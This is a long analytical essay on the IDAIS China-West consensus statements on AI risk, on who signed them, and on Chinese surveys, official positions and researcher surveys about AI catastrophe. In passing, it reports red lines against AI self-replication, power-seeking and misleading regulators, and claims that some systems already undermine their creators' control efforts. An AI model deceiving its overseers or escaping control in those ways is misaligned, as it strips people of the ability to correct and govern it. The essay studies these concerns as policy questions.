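The first statement came out of the October 2023 meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Its 19 signatories saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control, and feared that even well-behaved ones could destabilise or disempower existing institutions. They believed that "AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version, printed below the English in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), is slightly stronger, with "will" in place of "may". That may be only a translator's choice, but nobody had softened the sentence for readers in China. The signatories wanted registration, audits and clear red lines. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy.

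In Beijing in March 2024, 24 people said what those lines should be. Their text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), begins with "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" from misuse and loss of control. They proposed that no AI system should

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
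- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

The signatories wanted countries to keep AI products out of their markets unless the regulations in the producer's home country met a global standard, as verified by an international audit. Four of the 13 Chinese signatories came from business, including Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Such a rule could have shut their companies out of foreign markets. Signing is much easier than complying, but their signatures are still hard to explain as marketing.

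The Venice signatories dropped the word "existential" in September 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they wrote that loss of human control or malicious use could lead to catastrophic outcomes "for all of humanity", and that such risks could arrive at any time. The change hardly weakened the warning, since a catastrophe for all of humanity is about as bad as an existential one. They asked governments to agree on emergency plans and wanted developers to make a quantitative case that a powerful system is safe before releasing it. They also sought public and philanthropic money for ways to verify what developers, and eventually other states, claim about safety. In the longer term, they wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks.

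The 32 signatories of the Shanghai text of July 2025 went beyond forecasts and stated that some existing systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Of the dialogues' statements, this one deals most directly with loss of control. Outsiders can check its central claim against published tests, which they can't do with a prediction about coming decades. The signatories called for compulsory safety evaluations, monitoring before and after release, an international body to coordinate verifiable red lines, and research on systems that are safe by design.

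Unlike the earlier meetings, the fifth, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, was about people who misuse AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a report by the institute that Ya-Qin Zhang founded, reproduces the whole statement. The signatories expected that within a year, on current trends, people with very few resources would be able to mount some cyberattacks that once needed a state, and that the ability to mount biological attacks would follow soon after. They asked governments and developers to make a binding agreement on the levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and delay a release. They also wanted identity checks for users of the most dangerous models, the filtering of hazardous biology from the training data of openly released ones, and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. The statement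 mentions loss of control once, in its closing paragraph, among the broader risks ahead.

The most likely reason for the change is that the threat had become visible. The signatories wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and browser. Politics may also have contributed. Guest and colleagues had warned that discussing military uses, including cyberattacks, tends to make each side think about winning. The London text avoids this by covering only criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, who threaten both the United States and China.

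Someone who signed only the London text has not said that AI might escape human control and end humanity. A tally of Chinese scientists who fear extinction should therefore rest on the Oxford and Beijing texts, with Venice and Shanghai as support. It also shouldn't depend on single words, because the English and Chinese versions can differ. The English version of the London text puts trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Apparently none of the signatories who read both languages caught the difference before publication.

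### How many different people

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories from the first four meetings, with most of their positions. The table assigns people to countries by employer, so it counts a doctoral student in Zurich as Swiss and the staff of the Safe AI Forum as American. The Venice column includes Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song of Berkeley. One version of the Venice list omits them, but another marks both as signatories, and Zhang was one of the meeting's conveners.

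| | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 19 | 24 | 33 | 32 |
| United States | 6 | 5 | 12 | 11 |
| Canada | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Other countries | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Mainland China | 4 | 13 | 12 | 15 |
| Chinese signatories who had signed before | – | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Chinese signatories new to the series | 4 | 9 | 4 | 8 |

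The mainland Chinese row totals 44 signatures from 25 people. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed all four statements. Four others signed three: Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and HongJiang Zhang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy. These six people account for 20 of the 44 signatures. Of the rest, five signed two statements and 14 signed one.

*Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (Tsinghua IIIS, 2026) names the four founders as signatories, along with "numerous other" researchers. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang are therefore the only Chinese scientists to have signed all five texts.

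The repetition is partly deliberate. Guest and colleagues noted that inviting the same people back builds trust, while inviting new people spreads relationships more widely, and advised organisers to balance the two. At least half of the Chinese signatories were new at the Beijing meeting, and again at the Shanghai meeting, so the series does admit newcomers. But 12 of the 25 Chinese signatories come from three institutions: six from Tsinghua, three from the Beijing Academy and three from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Beijing Academy and the Shanghai AI Laboratory each co-hosted a meeting, and Tsinghua employs both Chinese founders.

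The rise in Chinese signatories, from four near Oxford to 13 in Beijing, is weak evidence that concern was spreading. A Beijing institution co-hosted the later meeting, and easier travel for Chinese experts would by itself explain much of the increase. The Chinese share of these lists, between a fifth and just over half, also means little, because the organisers of a dialogue between China and the West set out to invite many Chinese guests.

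### Selection and commitment

A sceptic could say that an American nonprofit whose purpose is to reduce extreme AI risks, funded by American foundations, brings together people likely to share its concern. It helps them agree on a text, then publishes it as a warning from the world's scientists. On this reading, the Chinese names show that the organisers were good at finding sympathetic people in China. IDAIS publishes the names of those who sign but not of those who decline, so we can't tell from the list how many said no.

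Selection explains why these people attended, but not why they hold the view. If organisers looking for worried Chinese scientists of high standing can find them repeatedly, then such scientists exist. But a list of participants can't show whether they are typical of Chinese experts.

The sceptical reading also fits the founders less well than the guests. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang helped to call the first meeting and have since signed strong claims in Chinese as well as English, two of them at meetings in China. At home, Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, publicised the Venice call in *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) and later posted the London text in full, and Yao's institute reported that he had signed in London. Guest and colleagues had suggested that organisers consider keeping some participants' names from the public to spare them political trouble, but Yao and Zhang signed publicly.

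It is hard to say how much the founders risked. The organisers say Chinese officials reacted enthusiastically to the Beijing red lines, and Zhang said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had drawn on IDAIS statements for their policies. If that is right, signing may have brought the founders influence at little risk. Guest and colleagues also expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American ones, which could limit what they said. But such limits are more likely to make someone keep quiet than invent a fear of extinction. Nothing obliged two eminent professors to start the series, so their decision to do so is better evidence of real concern than the names added later.

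## Whether the Chinese signatories speak for Chinese experts

The Chinese founders of the dialogues probably do fear an AI catastrophe, but their signatures don't show where they got the fear or how many of their colleagues share it. The best guide to where the concern came from is what Chinese scientists have written and said at home. The evidence on how common it is comes mainly from two surveys, and neither is very good.

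### Where the concern came from

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) date Chinese concern to the late 2010s in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. At least one prominent scientist was concerned earlier. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University who now chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, published an article in 2015 about a "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human brain.

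*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* summarises Huang's argument that engineers could approximate the brain in hardware or software, and that the resulting machine could then work without rest, cooperate at any scale and keep improving itself. He was mostly hopeful, but he admitted that nobody knew whether it would bring angels or devils. He ended with a line from Alan Turing that he had translated into Classical Chinese, so he was reading at least some Western authors. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which also discusses copying the brain, had appeared the year before. Huang may have read it or reached similar ideas on his own.

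In 2021 Huang and six co-authors wrote one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever people can). They traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the "uncontrollability of consciousness". Western researchers had already published a roughly similar list of causes. But parts of the paper are very odd. Huang and his co-authors recommend evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, then call this extremely difficult and decide that only emulating a whole brain would work. Somebody copying a Western paper would probably have produced a tidier one, so the oddities are weak evidence of independent thinking. They are also a reason not to rely on the paper as evidence that the danger is real.

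Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, argues much more from his own field. He complains that neural networks are fragile, opaque and hard to control. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, he said that researchers had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines came close to human intelligence, but had lost it while they were still rudimentary. He was mainly worried then about biased algorithms and deepfake fraud, and at the time he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons. He has also warned that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. His concern seems home-grown, but much of it is about harms well short of extinction. Zhang also has a commercial interest, as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products.

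The views of Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, show more Western influence. He worked for IBM in the United States for over a decade and began to speak publicly about safety only recently. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. He introduced it soon after METR, an American group that tests AI systems, published a similar graph in an influential blog post. The paper proposing the law also borrows its structure from the American computer scientist Judea Pearl. But Zhou's laboratory does much of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous abilities, so he can now check the concerns he took from the West against his own staff's results.

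The source of Andrew Yao's best-known warning is harder to trace. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans, and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." In the passage that Singer and colleagues quote, he names no other thinker and gives no technical argument.

Zeng Yi, who is now at Renmin University and heads a safety institute in Beijing, was almost as blunt at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026. *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that he said the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction has always existed, because people have not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. He added that nobody could build a completely safe AI, so people should never let it make their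 decisions, and that humans would lose control when they chose to give up their responsibility. He put more of the blame on people who stop overseeing AI, whereas Western accounts of loss of control more often start with a system that resists its overseers. His point about complete safety proves little by itself, because ordinary structures such as bridges are not completely safe either.

Chinese concern is therefore partly independent. Zhang's worry about control came from decades of work on the technology, and Zeng's emphasis is his own. But Huang and Zhou share ideas and sometimes whole frameworks with Western researchers, and nobody has shown that any of the five came to fear extinction without reading about it first. Their statements are at least not put on for foreigners, since most of the sources behind the profiles of Huang, Zhang and Zhou are in Chinese, many of them speeches to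 Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad.

### A safety institute for foreign visitors

The same scientists helped to set up an institution to address the concern. In 2023 Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced AI and study its risks, and several well-connected Chinese experts wanted a Chinese counterpart. When the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject at a Beijing Academy conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. The counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, first appeared in public in February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris.

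The association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its website was only in English, and its listed address was at Tsinghua. It mainly represented China in talks abroad and didn't test models itself, although some of its members did. Its name puts "safety" before "development" for English readers and after it for Chinese readers.

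In a document for the launch, the association proposed setting warning levels for any AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". That is strong language for a body that claims government support. But Yao, Zeng, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, who helped build the association, had all already signed IDAIS statements. Its existence shows their influence but does not add a new group of worried experts.

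Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. They also describe the association as a case of safety ideas spreading from abroad into a different political system. But Fu did not accept all of those ideas. Yoshua Bengio has warned that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. In an article about the launch, Fu replied that openness may make misuse easier but also makes problems easier to find. The disagreement with a leading Western ally is real, though Fu's position also suits a country whose companies are among the main developers of open models.

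### What two Chinese surveys found

Two years before he signed the 2023 extinction statement, Zeng surveyed people about existential risk. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, by Zeng and Sun, reports the results of the anonymous online questionnaire, which ran from 18 May to 14 July 2021. Zeng and Sun defined strong AI as AI that equals or surpasses humans in every aspect of intelligence. Of the 1,032 people who gave valid answers, 68 per cent thought it would pose an existential risk and 77 per cent thought people should develop it. At least 45 per cent must have said both, unless many respondents skipped a question.

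Those percentages do not describe Chinese AI experts. Only about 300 of the respondents worked in AI, and they were less likely than the others to see an existential risk. The researchers posted the questionnaire publicly and shared it on the messaging service WeChat, including among friends, which probably attracted people already interested in the subject.

Zeng and Sun also invited 63 people who held honours from Chinese computing and AI organisations. In this group 72 per cent saw an existential risk, which works out at 44 of 61 answers. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and this one was not random. Huang had joined the early discussions about the survey and helped to contact the organisations, so two of the scientists best known for worrying about AI were involved in finding the respondents.

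The survey's date makes it more valuable than its sampling suggests. Respondents answered before ChatGPT and the extinction statement, and when asked what risks strong AI posed, they most often mentioned problems that would follow if people couldn't control it. The concern had therefore spread beyond a handful of professors before the Western campaign of 2023. But answering yes to the question about existential risk, like signing the 2023 statement, doesn't show how likely someone thinks that risk is. Many respondents were also thinking of a distant prospect, and only three of the honoured experts expected human-level AI by 2030.

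A later survey gives a very different impression. In April 2024, Corvino and Li questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024). They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan (at most $2.80).

The students ranked AI that does not share human aims last among the listed causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Seventeen per cent agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64 per cent disagreed. A six-month worldwide pause in developing large AI systems had the support of 35 per cent, while 43 per cent opposed it.

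| | Zeng and Sun | Corvino and Li |
|---|---|---|
| When | May–July 2021 | April 2024 |
| Who answered | 1,032 people, 29% of them working in AI | 1,028 students at two elite universities |
| Technology in question | AI at or above human level | AI in general |
| See a threat to human existence | 68% | 17% |
| Favourable view | 77% say people should develop it | 80% say AI will do more good than harm |

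The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between 68 and 17 per cent doesn't show that Chinese opinion shifted that much in three years. Zeng and Sun asked about a machine that was by definition at least as intelligent as people, while only half of the students expected AI ever to become more intelligent than humans. Someone could both fear such a machine and doubt that anyone will build it. The students could also choose a neutral answer, and 19 per cent did.

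AI's last place in the ranking is also weak evidence that most of these students weren't worried, because a ranking gives no probabilities. American adults had also put AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked an almost identical question. When Corvino and Li asked which AI risk concerned the students most, existential risk was the second most common first choice, after surveillance and loss of privacy. The 64 per cent who disagreed that AI could threaten humanity are better evidence.

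Corvino and Li warn that students may have hidden their real opinions because the researchers collected their WeChat identities to pay them. Yet the students named surveillance as their greatest worry, which they would not have done if they were giving only answers the authorities like. Their 85 per cent support for regulation by the Chinese government is harder to trust.

These students are not experts, but many will go on to influential jobs, and both campuses have strong AI programmes. If the fear of extinction were common among their teachers, more of the students might have come to share it.

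### Scepticism about an intelligence explosion

The signatories may differ from other Chinese researchers partly because they disagree about how AI will develop. Many Western warnings involve an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better and better AI systems at an accelerating pace. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But participants who knew Chinese research communities reported widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion.

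The evidence for this is thin, and Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative. They quote only one participant on China, a Chinese professor who had raised the subject on the social network Weibo. The professor said that people there thought an explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies just wanted to make money from applications. But people on Weibo are not a sample of scientists, and those who think an explosion is years away still think it is possible. Participants described similar doubts in Germany and Britain, so Silicon Valley may be the exception rather than China.

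Someone who rejects the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion can still fear a slower loss of control. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), a collection of interviews and writing by China specialists, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab describes Chinese scientists who expect human-level AI to come gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world. Qian links this expectation to China's strength in manufacturing and shortage of chips. A gradual path would give people more time to notice a problem, but they might still be unable to fix it.

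The scepticism may also be fading, at least in companies. Thompson mentions a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, committed the company to building artificial general intelligence. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies took this goal and self-improving AI more seriously than most observers believed. He also said they expect to build on American safety work instead of doing the hard part themselves. That would explain how a company could pursue powerful AI while saying little about its dangers.

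The signatories therefore probably represent a senior minority. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an analysis for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Lee (2026) writes that the community concerned with the risks of the most advanced AI is small and has much less authority than the security and industrial ministries. Singer and colleagues likewise call the association's position a minority one in Chinese AI policy. But these are judgments about influence, and a view with little power in government can still be common among scientists. Neither survey sampled Chinese AI researchers at random, so the size of the minority is unknown.

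### September 2026

Warnings from inside Anthropic gave Chinese officials and commentators a reason to state their own views. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from the company and wrote that AI might destroy all humans. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI's aims match human ones), agreed and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. Another team leader, Samuel Marks, wrote that it could happen within a few years and that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Critics who associate the fear with high rank in the industry could cite Marks's remark about seniority.

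Chinese state media reported these warnings without much hostility. 环球网's *美研究员发出“末日警告”：AI若失控，可能会在将来毁灭人类* (2026), from the Chinese-language site of the state-run newspaper Global Times, retold an Axios report the day after it appeared. It included critics' suspicion that AI companies were hyping their products and seeking favourable rules, but also Axios's impression that alarm inside the companies was growing. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, noted that the site of another state newspaper, Guangming Daily, also carried the report.

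The tone changed when China became part of the argument. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development worldwide. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, and urged the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. When a reporter asked about the essay two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to the Associated Press article *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

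Guo made that remark in answer to a question about an essay that treated China as a danger. He did not say that AI was safe, and the remark is not evidence of what Chinese scientists think of the warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Marks. It is easy to misread as a rejection of extinction risk because Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), introduces it straight after Silicon Valley's fears that AI will destroy humanity.

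Global Times attacked Amodei's motives. Its editorial, quoted in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War' tactic* (2026), called his essay a "Cold War playbook". In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang called the proposals hostile and groundless. Western critics make a similar complaint that talk of catastrophe serves AI companies, but here a state newspaper is making it about a foreign competitor. The suspicion may be right about the chip restrictions, which would help Anthropic against Chinese rivals, but it applies much less to Coxon, who had just given up his job.

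In another Global Times article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that Washington's focus on containing China risked pushing safety and long-term risks aside. Xin studies American politics, and the article's other outside expert was an industry analyst. Like Xiang, neither is an AI scientist, so their comments cannot show whether Chinese researchers agreed with the warning.

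The scientists that 环球网, Global Times' Chinese site, did cite against talk of doom belonged to a United Nations panel. Its *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (2026) reported on 23 September that several panel members had criticised such language at an event in New York. The first one it named was an executive at Google DeepMind, so the story relied partly on a senior technologist at a Western company for its scepticism.

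### A danger the state expects to govern

Chinese officials had been writing about loss of control for two years by then. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the language to a September 2024 safety framework issued under the guidance of China's internet regulator. Its drafters would not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. An expanded version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website then said the aim was to guard against risks to human survival.

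In May 2026 Chinese regulators told developers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour. In July Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control. These statements show that the government considers the danger real enough to plan for. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology". This is consistent with the government's statements, because a person can believe both that a technology might escape control and that a competent state will prevent it.

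The security services have more urgent worries than extinction. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September that listed six kinds of AI risk and did not mention extinction. He began with hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts to stir up unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring, and more Chinese technology, but did not propose slowing AI development. Lee reports that when Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything.

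### What scientists can safely say

These priorities affect what Chinese scientists say in public. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that prudent people avoid contradicting Party guidelines and that some repeat messages they have been told to promote. Experts have more freedom where the leadership hasn't settled on a position. A public statement is therefore more informative if it came before there was an official line or went well beyond it.

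Xi has said that AI must stay under human control, so a professor who now says the same risks nothing and may gain influence or invitations abroad. Such a statement is therefore weak evidence that the professor is worried. The answers that Zeng and Sun collected in 2021, Zhang's speech of 2022 and Yao's warning of July 2024 deserve more weight because they came before the first official framework on loss of control, though Yao's warning came only two months before. Zeng's speech of July 2026 came after the framework, but he talked about extinction, which Chen's essay on AI risks left out.

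Counting every Chinese statement about "AI safety" would also exaggerate concern about catastrophe, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A speech about AI *anquan* may be about rogue AI, hackers or politically unwelcome posts.

Other pressures make scientists sound less worried than they are. The government wants more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, so anyone who calls for a slowdown is arguing against government policy. Lee adds that Chinese developers usually have more to fear from breaking rules on political content than from their models' future capabilities. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for severe risks but does not publish the results, so silence from such a company is poor evidence that its scientists are calm. Public optimism is also somewhat weaker evidence than it appears,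 because it suits the policy of rapid adoption.

Huang's changing advice shows how hard it can be to tell sincere opinion from caution. He signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. In 2025 he said the right response to the risks was to build stronger shields, not to blunt the spear. He may have decided that a pause was unrealistic, as many Western researchers did, or he may have been adapting to a government that wanted AI everywhere. Either way, he kept saying AI was dangerous. Official priorities gave him more reason to change his policy advice than his warnings, so the warnings are probably a better guide to what he thinks.

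## What surveys of AI researchers show by region and workplace

Surveys are a better test than the 2023 extinction statement of whether non-Western and academic experts also worry about AI catastrophe. Surveyors choose whom to ask before they know anyone's views, and they record both "yes" and "no" answers, whereas nobody knows how many researchers read the statement and decided not to sign it. Surveyors can also ask people in different countries and kinds of job the same question. If concern about AI catastrophe came from working at a rich Western company, professors and researchers from other parts of the world should be less worried.

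Most people invited to take part in surveys don't respond, and a small change of wording can change the answers a lot. Two of the largest surveys of AI researchers also seem to contradict each other. In one, the typical researcher put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5 per cent, while in the other only about 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry.

### Estimates of extinction in 2023

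In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed a survey to people who had published in 2022 in one of six leading AI venues. The survey took about 16 minutes, and the group eventually offered everyone $50 to complete it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, or 15 per cent.

Nearly all the respondents answered one of three questions about extinction. The largest group, 1,321 people, gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 per cent, and the mean was higher, at 16 per cent, because a minority gave very high numbers. All respondents also divided 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects of AI that can do every task better than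 people. Fifty-eight per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, although 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

The respondents answered more than two years before the London signatories described AI that could break into every major operating system, and they might answer differently today. But Grace and colleagues compared the answers by workplace and by region, which can't be done with a list of signatories. The table gives the median probability in each group.

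| | Extinction or similar | Extremely bad outcome | Bad on balance | Extremely good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in academia | 5% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Works in industry | 5% | 5% | 15% | 12.75% |
| First degree in Asia | 10% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| First degree in North America | 5% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| First degree elsewhere | 5% (Europe) | 5% | 17.5% | 10% |

Academics and industry researchers gave the same median chance of extinction. That counts against the privilege charge when it claims that the fear serves AI companies, especially since anonymous answers don't bring a company publicity. It counts less against a charge aimed at executives, because the typical industry respondent wrote research papers.

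The median answer from people educated in Asia was twice that of the others, which seems to give even stronger support to the reply that experts elsewhere worry too. But "region" here means the place where someone took a first degree. Dawn Song, who studied at Tsinghua and works at Berkeley, would count under Asia, as would an engineer who took a first degree in Delhi and moved to California at 22. The comparison is therefore relevant to the cultural version of the charge, which depends on upbringing. It provides little evidence about researchers who live and work in Asia now, and it can't be used for China alone, because "Asia" also includes India, Japan, South Korea and many other countries.

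The gap between 10 and 5 per cent is also less reliable than it looks. The paper does not give the number of people in each regional group, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. People asked for a probability also tend to choose round numbers. If hardly anyone answers 6, 7, 8 or 9, a group's median jumps from 5 to 10 as soon as half its members say 10 or more. Across the whole sample, between 41 and 51 per cent said 10 or more, depending on the question. One group's median could therefore be twice as high as another's even if the share of its members who said 10 or more was only a few percentage points higher.

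Rewording the question produced a gap of the same size. A group of 661 people gave a median probability of 10 per cent that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. A separate group, asked about AI causing either outcome in any way, gave a median of 5 per cent, even though the broader event must be at least as likely. Mentioning loss of control apparently raised the estimates.

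The regional gap disappears on the question about long-run effects, where people educated in Asia gave the same 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome as everyone else and a higher chance of an extremely good one. They also expected AI to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did, which may help explain why they were more hopeful but no less afraid. The safest conclusion is that researchers educated in Asia were no less worried about extinction than those educated in the West. That weakens the claim that the fear is a product of Western culture, even if they were not twice as worried.

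### The argument over AI Impacts' questions

Critics of the AI Impacts survey say its questions produced much of the worry. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that AI Impacts writes its questions from the viewpoint of people who already fear AI doom. He also pointed out that respondents to some questions must assume AI will surpass people at everything, which not every researcher believes. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it matters whether most people building AI think existential risk is a concern, and that the way to find out is to ask them.

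Dietterich is right that the question on long-run effects begins with that assumption. But the three questions about extinction don't include it, so respondents who thought such AI impossible could answer zero. The median answers to those three questions were still 5, 5 and 10 per cent, so the assumption can't explain them.

His broader complaint is harder to answer. People asked for the percentage chance of extinction tend to give a number, and someone who has never thought about the matter may choose 5 per cent because it sounds small. Grace and colleagues cite a forecasting study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower after the graduates saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers than most graduates, but the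 way a question is asked probably affects their answers too.

Grace and colleagues reply that respondents who had thought more about the question gave a median of 9 per cent, against 5 for those who had thought less, so more reflection probably wouldn't bring the estimates down to almost nothing. This is weak evidence, since they admit elsewhere that people may think a lot about the risk because it already worries them. One of their tables on this subject also cannot be right, because it reports that 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 per cent chance, while another table puts the same group's median for that outcome at 5.

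The people behind the survey aren't neutral either. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which also recommended money for IDAIS's organisers, paid for the survey. Jan Brauner, one of the survey's senior authors, had helped to write the 2023 extinction statement a few months earlier. These ties are a good reason to examine the questions closely, but they aren't evidence that the respondents were insincere.

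Most respondents were not campaigners either. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, though it linked to earlier surveys that gave a fair idea of the contents. About 10 per cent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who agreed to be named include Yoshua Bengio, Dan Hendrycks and Tsinghua's Xianyuan Zhan, who all signed the 2023 statement, but a few signatories cannot move the median of more than a thousand answers.

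Some of the other answers would be of little use to campaigners. Of 671 people who answered a question about public concern over future AI risks, 55 per cent said it was largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Over the next five years, 35 per cent of respondents wanted AI to progress more slowly than it does now, and 38 per cent wanted it to progress faster. Seventy per cent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. Many respondents seem to have thought that there was some real danger but that the public was worried for bad reasons.

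The 85 per cent who did not answer may have held other views. Among those who replied, 58 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. Among everyone invited, that share would be about 9 per cent if none of the non-respondents agreed, and about 94 per cent if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the result depends on non-respondents resembling the people who replied.

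Grace and colleagues checked this by looking up public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Industry researchers were 61 per cent as likely to respond as the average invited person, and people in Asia were 84 per cent as likely, so the survey under-represents both groups, industry researchers more than people in Asia. This probably made little difference to the overall medians, since industry respondents gave the same answer as academics, and people educated in Asia gave an equal or higher one. But the check compared people's jobs and locations, not their opinions, so it can't rule out that less worried researchers were less likely to respond.

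### What researchers in 92 countries worry about most

A team at University College London let researchers name their own worries. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes their survey, which ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team picked 99,516 people at random from those who had written papers on AI in a large online archive, including scientists in other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. They analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote something.

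Only 3.4 per cent of those answers, about 126, concerned existential risk. One reads "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6 per cent, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use, misinformation and job losses. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers worry mainly about how people use the technology, and that a few powerful voices have given the public a false picture of the field.

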